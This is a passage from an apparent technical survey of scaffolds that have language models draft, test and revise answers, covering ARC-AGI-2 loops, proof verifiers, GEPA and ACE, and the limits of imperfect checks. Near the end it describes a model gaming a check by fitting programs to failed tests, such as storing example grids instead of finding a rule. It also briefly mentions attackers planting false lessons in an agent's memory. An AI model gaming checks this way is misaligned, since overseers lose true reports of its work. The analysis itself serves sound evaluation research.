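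Some searches are also too long for one chain. Gandhi and colleagues kept to four numbers in Countdown because searches with five could run to 60,000 tokens, while their model could read only 4,096. A fifth number adds a first round of 40 possible moves, so the number of complete sequences of moves grows from 1,152 to 46,080. Larger context windows allow longer searches, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy jumped during training when DeepSeek raised the limit on its output from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. But a single chain still keeps every dead end in the context. A program that stores the tree can discard failed branches, explore several others at once and give the model only the state it needs for the next step.

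## Loops that use an outside check

In RefineBench, reasoning models fixed most of their omissions only when given hints drawn from reference answers, which nobody has for a new problem. But some problems come with a check that a program can run without having the answer, such as a set of tests or a few solved examples. Loops of drafting and revision work much better on these problems, even with models that already reason at length.

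### Puzzles with solved examples

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2025. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that every puzzle has its own rule, grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and the solver gets two attempts. At least two untrained people solved each puzzle in the foundation's trials.

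A model can write its guess at a grid puzzle's rule as a program. A scaffold then runs the program on the example inputs and compares the results with the known outputs. This check takes almost no compute, and it doesn't rely on an oracle label because it doesn't use the answer to the test grid.

The check is also incomplete, because many programs can fit the same three examples. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a puzzle in which every example has a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One of the test grids has a yellow line that stops short of the edge, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for a red line can reproduce every example and still fail the test.

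### Poetiq's loop

In November 2025, a company called Poetiq reached the top of the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with a scaffold around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The code that Hale (2025) posted and the account in TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) together give this procedure:

1. The scaffold starts several solvers in parallel, each with different random seeds.
2. In each solver, the model writes a program based on the examples.
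3. The scaffold runs the program on the example inputs and checks the outputs.
4. If the program fails, the model receives feedback and writes a new version. The solver repeats this up to a fixed number of times.
5. The scaffold applies each solver's final program to the test grid and groups the programs that produce the same output.
6. It puts the groups that passed every example first, with the largest group at the top. The first two outputs on the list become the two attempts.

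This method combines the revision loop of Self-Refine with the vote of self-consistency. The examples determine which programs need revision and which get priority in the vote. The vote helps when the examples don't settle the answer, since programs that fit them for the wrong reasons may produce different outputs for the test grid.

Chollet and colleagues verified that Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. TechTalks reports that Poetiq's system makes fewer than two requests per problem on average, but that figure can hardly apply to a run this expensive. The fairest comparison at the time was probably Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own slow reasoning mode, which scored 45% and cost more than twice as much as the loop, at $77.16 per puzzle.

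That lead did not last long. By February 2026, Deep Think had reached 84.6% at $13.62 per puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026).

Nobody seems to have compared Poetiq's loop with a plain vote that costs $31 per puzzle. The closest evidence is in *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026), which took a vote over 16 samples from Gemini 3 Pro on a different set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The score rose from 21.7% to 28.3%. The prompts differed too, but a gain of about 7 points makes it unlikely that voting alone produced Poetiq's 23-point gain.

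### Whether stronger models gain less

Imbue ran the same loop on three models of very different strength. The loop keeps a population of programs for each puzzle, starting with one that returns the grid unchanged. In each round, it picks a program, favouring those with high scores, and prompts the model to change it, showing which cells of each example were wrong. A quarter of the time, the model instead combines ideas from three programs. The loop stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if two programs score high enough.

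Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2*, tested another loop, called ABPR. It runs eight solvers in parallel, each with one first draft and up to nine repairs, and votes on the results. Both groups used the 120 public evaluation puzzles. The last column gives the gain as a share of the puzzles that the model had failed without the loop:

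| Loop and model | Without loop | With loop | Gain as share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbue, Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 25% |
| Imbue, Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 42% |
| Imbue, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | 59% |
| ABPR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking | 3.8% | 5.0% | 1% |
| ABPR, GPT-5.2 at low effort | 8.3% | 30.0% | 24% |
| ABPR, Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 53.3% | 32% |
| ABPR, GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 98.3% | 89% |

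When the starting score is high, the gain in percentage points is smaller because few failures remain. But the loops fixed a larger share of those failures when the model was stronger. In intrinsic self-correction, a high starting score means the model has many right answers that it can change to wrong ones, whereas here it doesn't revise a program that already fits the examples.

When strong models fail, their programs may also be closer to correct. Qiu and colleagues found that repair works best when the first program is close to the right rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 5.0% when it repaired its own programs, but when it repaired a set of Gemini 3 Pro's programs, their score rose from 27.9% to 42.9%.

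The ABPR baselines warrant some caution. The 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro matches the score Chollet and colleagues give for other, unpublished puzzles, so Qiu and colleagues may have taken their baselines from the leaderboard. The public puzzles have also been online since 2025, so newer models may have seen some in training. GPT-5.5's gain amounts to 16 puzzles.

PoTRE gives a less favourable picture. It runs four different procedures on each puzzle: a debate between a proposer and a critic, a team with a planner, a search over eight programs, and a direct chain of thought. A last call compares their answers with the examples and settles on one. These are the numbers of public puzzles solved with a single attempt:

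| System | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 3 | 31 |
| Planning team | 5 | 38 |
| Search over eight programs | 35 | 50 |
| Direct chain of thought | 28 | 89 |
| Full system | 46 | 94 |
| Vote over 16 samples | 44 | 96 |
| At least one of the four procedures right | 53 | 102 |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the whole system solved five more puzzles than its simplest part and two fewer than a plain vote. Kankariya and Arık report a gain of 19 points for this model, but their baseline is a prompt that scored 59.2%, while their own direct chain scored 74.2%. The debate and the planning team did badly on both models even though the scaffold ran their programs and returned the errors, so an outside check isn't enough to make every scaffold work well.

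The harness affects scores so much that results from different groups are hard to compare. PoTRE solved 86.7% of the puzzles with Gemini 3.1 Pro when given two attempts, but Imbue reported 88.1% for the same model on the same puzzles without a loop.

Single models have since caught up with the best loops. In ARC Prize's *Results*, as of 17 November 2026, GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%. The list doesn't specify the test set, but its 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 matches the score on unpublished puzzles in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). A loop could add at most about 4 to 6 points to the top three scores.

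A harness can still make a large difference on longer tasks. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with a harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9%, at a lower total cost and a lower effort setting, with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The second harness improves the model's memory of its own work without adding a critic or a search tree.

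### Choosing programs and repairing them

Testing programs on examples can help pick the best one or show the model what to repair. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) tried to separate these two benefits on the older and easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, using DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode turned off.

The model solved 15.5% of 400 puzzles when asked directly and 30.0% with a chain of thought. In Moghe and Chin's pipeline, the model first describes possible patterns in five calls, and later calls turn the descriptions into five programs. The pipeline then uses the examples to choose which two outputs to submit. It scored 57.5% at $0.25 per puzzle.

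When Moghe and Chin stopped the model from revising its programs after they failed examples, the score fell by only 0.75 points. Better selection could not have added much either, since choosing programs by their results on the examples already achieved about 95% of the best score possible with the candidates. The score was mainly limited by the quality of the ideas behind the programs. Moghe and Chin therefore let the model drop an idea and request a new search for patterns when its program kept failing. This use of failed tests helped more than revision did, raising the score to 67.25% at a cost of $0.62.

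Qiu and colleagues found that repair helped more when the feedback was detailed. They had the models write programs in Prolog, a language in which a program proves a goal by proving smaller goals. Their method, ABPR, records this proof as a tree. The model then looks for the step where correct smaller goals lead to a wrong conclusion, and changes the rule behind that step. Suppose a program wrongly counts two squares as connected only if they are at most two moves apart. The output shows that there is an error, and the model can use the tree to trace it to the definition of "connected".

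Gemini 3 Pro scored 43.3% with only failed outputs and error messages as feedback, and 53.3% when it also received the proof tree. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 49.2% to 56.7%. Some of this gain may be specific to Prolog, where the proof trees partly made up for the difficulty of writing correct programs. On another set of pattern puzzles, Prolog programs scored 39.6% with plain feedback and 88.6% with proof trees, but Python programs reached 81.6% with plain feedback.

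### Olympiad proofs and a prompted checker

A proof in ordinary language offers no examples to run, so a person or a model has to judge it. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, left this to the model that had written the proof. They tried the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for rigour above all, and for an honest partial result if a full proof is out of reach.
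2. The model reviews and improves its solution, which also gives it a second budget of reasoning tokens.
3. In a separate call, a verifier prompt has the model go through the proof line by line. It must label each problem as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or as a gap in the justification. The prompt forbids it to repair anything.
4. The model revises the proof using this list, and the verifier reads it again.
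5. The program accepts a proof that passes five checks in a row, and gives up on one that still has major problems after ten rounds.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Their baseline scores were 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% of the available points. The baselines came from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions. Each model wrote 32 solutions and then picked one by comparing them in pairs. This is a stronger baseline than a single answer because it also uses extra computation and has the model judge its own solutions. But the pipeline and the baselines used different prompts and unequal amounts of computation, and six problems are a small sample.

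This is intrinsic self-correction as defined for the GSM8K experiments, because no information enters from outside the model, but it worked much better than it had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models were far stronger, and the verifier read a complete proof in a fresh context, which gave it more to examine than a short answer would. Huang and Yang did not test these explanations separately.

Requiring a proof to pass the check several times in a row also makes verification stricter. Suppose the verifier passes a faulty proof 30% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound one 10% of the time. If each check were independent, only 0.2% of faulty proofs would pass five in a row, compared with 59% of sound proofs. The remaining sound proofs would get further chances after revision. Real checks are not independent, however, because a model that cannot detect a certain flaw may miss it every time.

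Google DeepMind extended the approach to research mathematics with Aletheia, which Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. A generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on Gemini Deep Think, pass a proof between them until the verifier accepts it or the budget runs out. Aletheia can also search the literature, partly to avoid inventing references.

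The team ran Aletheia on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its verifier helped narrow the output to about 200 candidate solutions, which people then graded. Roughly two thirds were fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 that were technically correct, only 13 answered the question Erdős had evidently meant, while the rest answered an easier interpretation of it.

That record is much worse than the one on the Olympiad, in large part because the problems are so difficult. Right answers were rare, as they were when GPT-4 checked its own answers to the Game of 24, so even a fairly careful verifier would approve more wrong answers than right ones. A formal proof checker would reject the flawed arguments, but it would not detect that a theorem misstates the original question.

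### Lessons that carry over to new tasks

Reflexion discards its lessons when a task ends. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys later systems that keep them. For example, ExpeL draws general insights from pairs of successful and failed attempts, and Voyager collects working code to reuse.

GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) presented in *GEPA*, instead rewrites the prompt that a system uses for every task of a certain kind. It needs a set of practice tasks and a way to score them:

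1. Start with a pool that contains one prompt, and score it on a validation set.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few practice tasks, keeping the full record of each run.
3. Show a model the records, the scores and any error messages, and have it write a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If it does no better, discard it.
5. If it does better, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
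6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average.

In step 2, GEPA chooses among the prompts that have the best score on at least one validation task. It can therefore still choose a prompt with a mediocre average score if that prompt is the only one that handles a certain type of question. GEPA can also merge two prompts that improved different parts of a system.

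Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. They gave GRPO 24,000 runs of the task. GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer. Their first version reported these scores for the open model Qwen3 8B:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer, checking claims against several articles | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
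| IFBench, following exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| PUPA, answering without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |

As in Reflexion, the model can read which search failed and write an instruction to prevent that failure, but the test questions here are new, so the answer key can't leak into the results. The comparison is less conclusive about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO barely changed the HotpotQA score and adjusted only a small set of added weights. More or better training might have had a larger effect.

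*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACE, a method that stores lessons in a growing list. The model attempts a task under one prompt, draws lessons from the record of the attempt under a second, and turns them into short entries under a third. Ordinary code then adds the entries to the list. ACE doesn't have the model rewrite the whole list, because doing so can destroy it. In one run of an earlier method, a model cut 18,282 tokens of notes to 122 in a single step, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the score without any notes.

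On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated phone apps, ACE raised DeepSeek V3.1's score from 42.4% to 59.4%. Without access to correct answers, the score still reached 57.2%, since the apps show whether a command worked. Labelling figures in financial reports provides no such feedback, and ACE lowered the score on that task from 70.7% to 67.3% when it learned during the test without correct answers.

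Tayal and colleagues list further risks of keeping lessons. Outdated lessons mislead an agent when its surroundings change, and an attacker can plant false ones. Even when a tool reports an error accurately, the model may blame the wrong step and draw a bad lesson.

### When the check accepts wrong answers

If a verifier never makes a mistake, each retry can only help. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, examined what happens when it sometimes accepts a wrong answer, as test suites do when they miss a case. Suppose that a loop draws new answers until one passes. In each attempt, let $p$ be the chance of a right answer that passes and $q$ the chance of a wrong answer that passes. After up to $k$ attempts, the chance of returning a right answer is

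$$\frac{p}{p+q}\left(1-(1-p-q)^k\right)$$

As the number of attempts grows, this approaches $p/(p+q)$. More computation cannot raise it above that limit, because the loop stops at the first answer that passes, right or wrong.

False passes matter most on hard questions. Take a test that accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. On half the questions the model is right 80% of the time, and on the other half 2% of the time:

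| Attempts allowed | Right answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Nothing passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0% | 5.9% | 53.1% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 14.2% | 34.6% |
| 10 | 54.8% | 30.9% | 14.2% |
| 30 | 57.1% | 41.8% | 1.2% |

The loop soon solves the easy questions, so nearly all later attempts go to the hard ones, where an answer that passes the check is wrong about five times out of six. Going from 10 attempts to 30 raises the share of questions answered correctly by 2 percentage points and the share answered wrongly by 11. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts in this example is two.

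Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. They let models retry until a program passed the standard HumanEval or MBPP tests, then checked it with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the larger set. As a result, some weak models could never match a single answer from a strong model, however many times they retried. When wrong programs carried a realistic penalty, the best number of attempts was usually under ten.

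This weakens the hope that many cheap attempts can replace an expensive model. They seemed to do so in the repeated-sampling experiments on software bugs, but the number of bugs counted as fixed depended on the tests being correct.

Revision can make false passes more common than the formula suggests, because a model that sees the failed test can write a program to fit it instead of passing by luck, as independent samples do when a test is weak. An ARC program might pass every example by storing the example grids and returning them, without containing a rule. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on training models for these puzzles, therefore gives equal weight to a program's accuracy on the test grid and its fit to the examples.

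Developers can reduce the damage by adding a second, different check. Poetiq's vote is one such check, because programs that fit the examples by accident seldom agree on the test grid. Imbue bases 90% of a program's score on the examples, 7% on a model's judgement of whether the rule suits the test grids, and 3% on simplicity, meaning fewer fixed colours and numbers. Imbue found that among programs that fit all the examples, the simpler ones were slightly more likely to be right.
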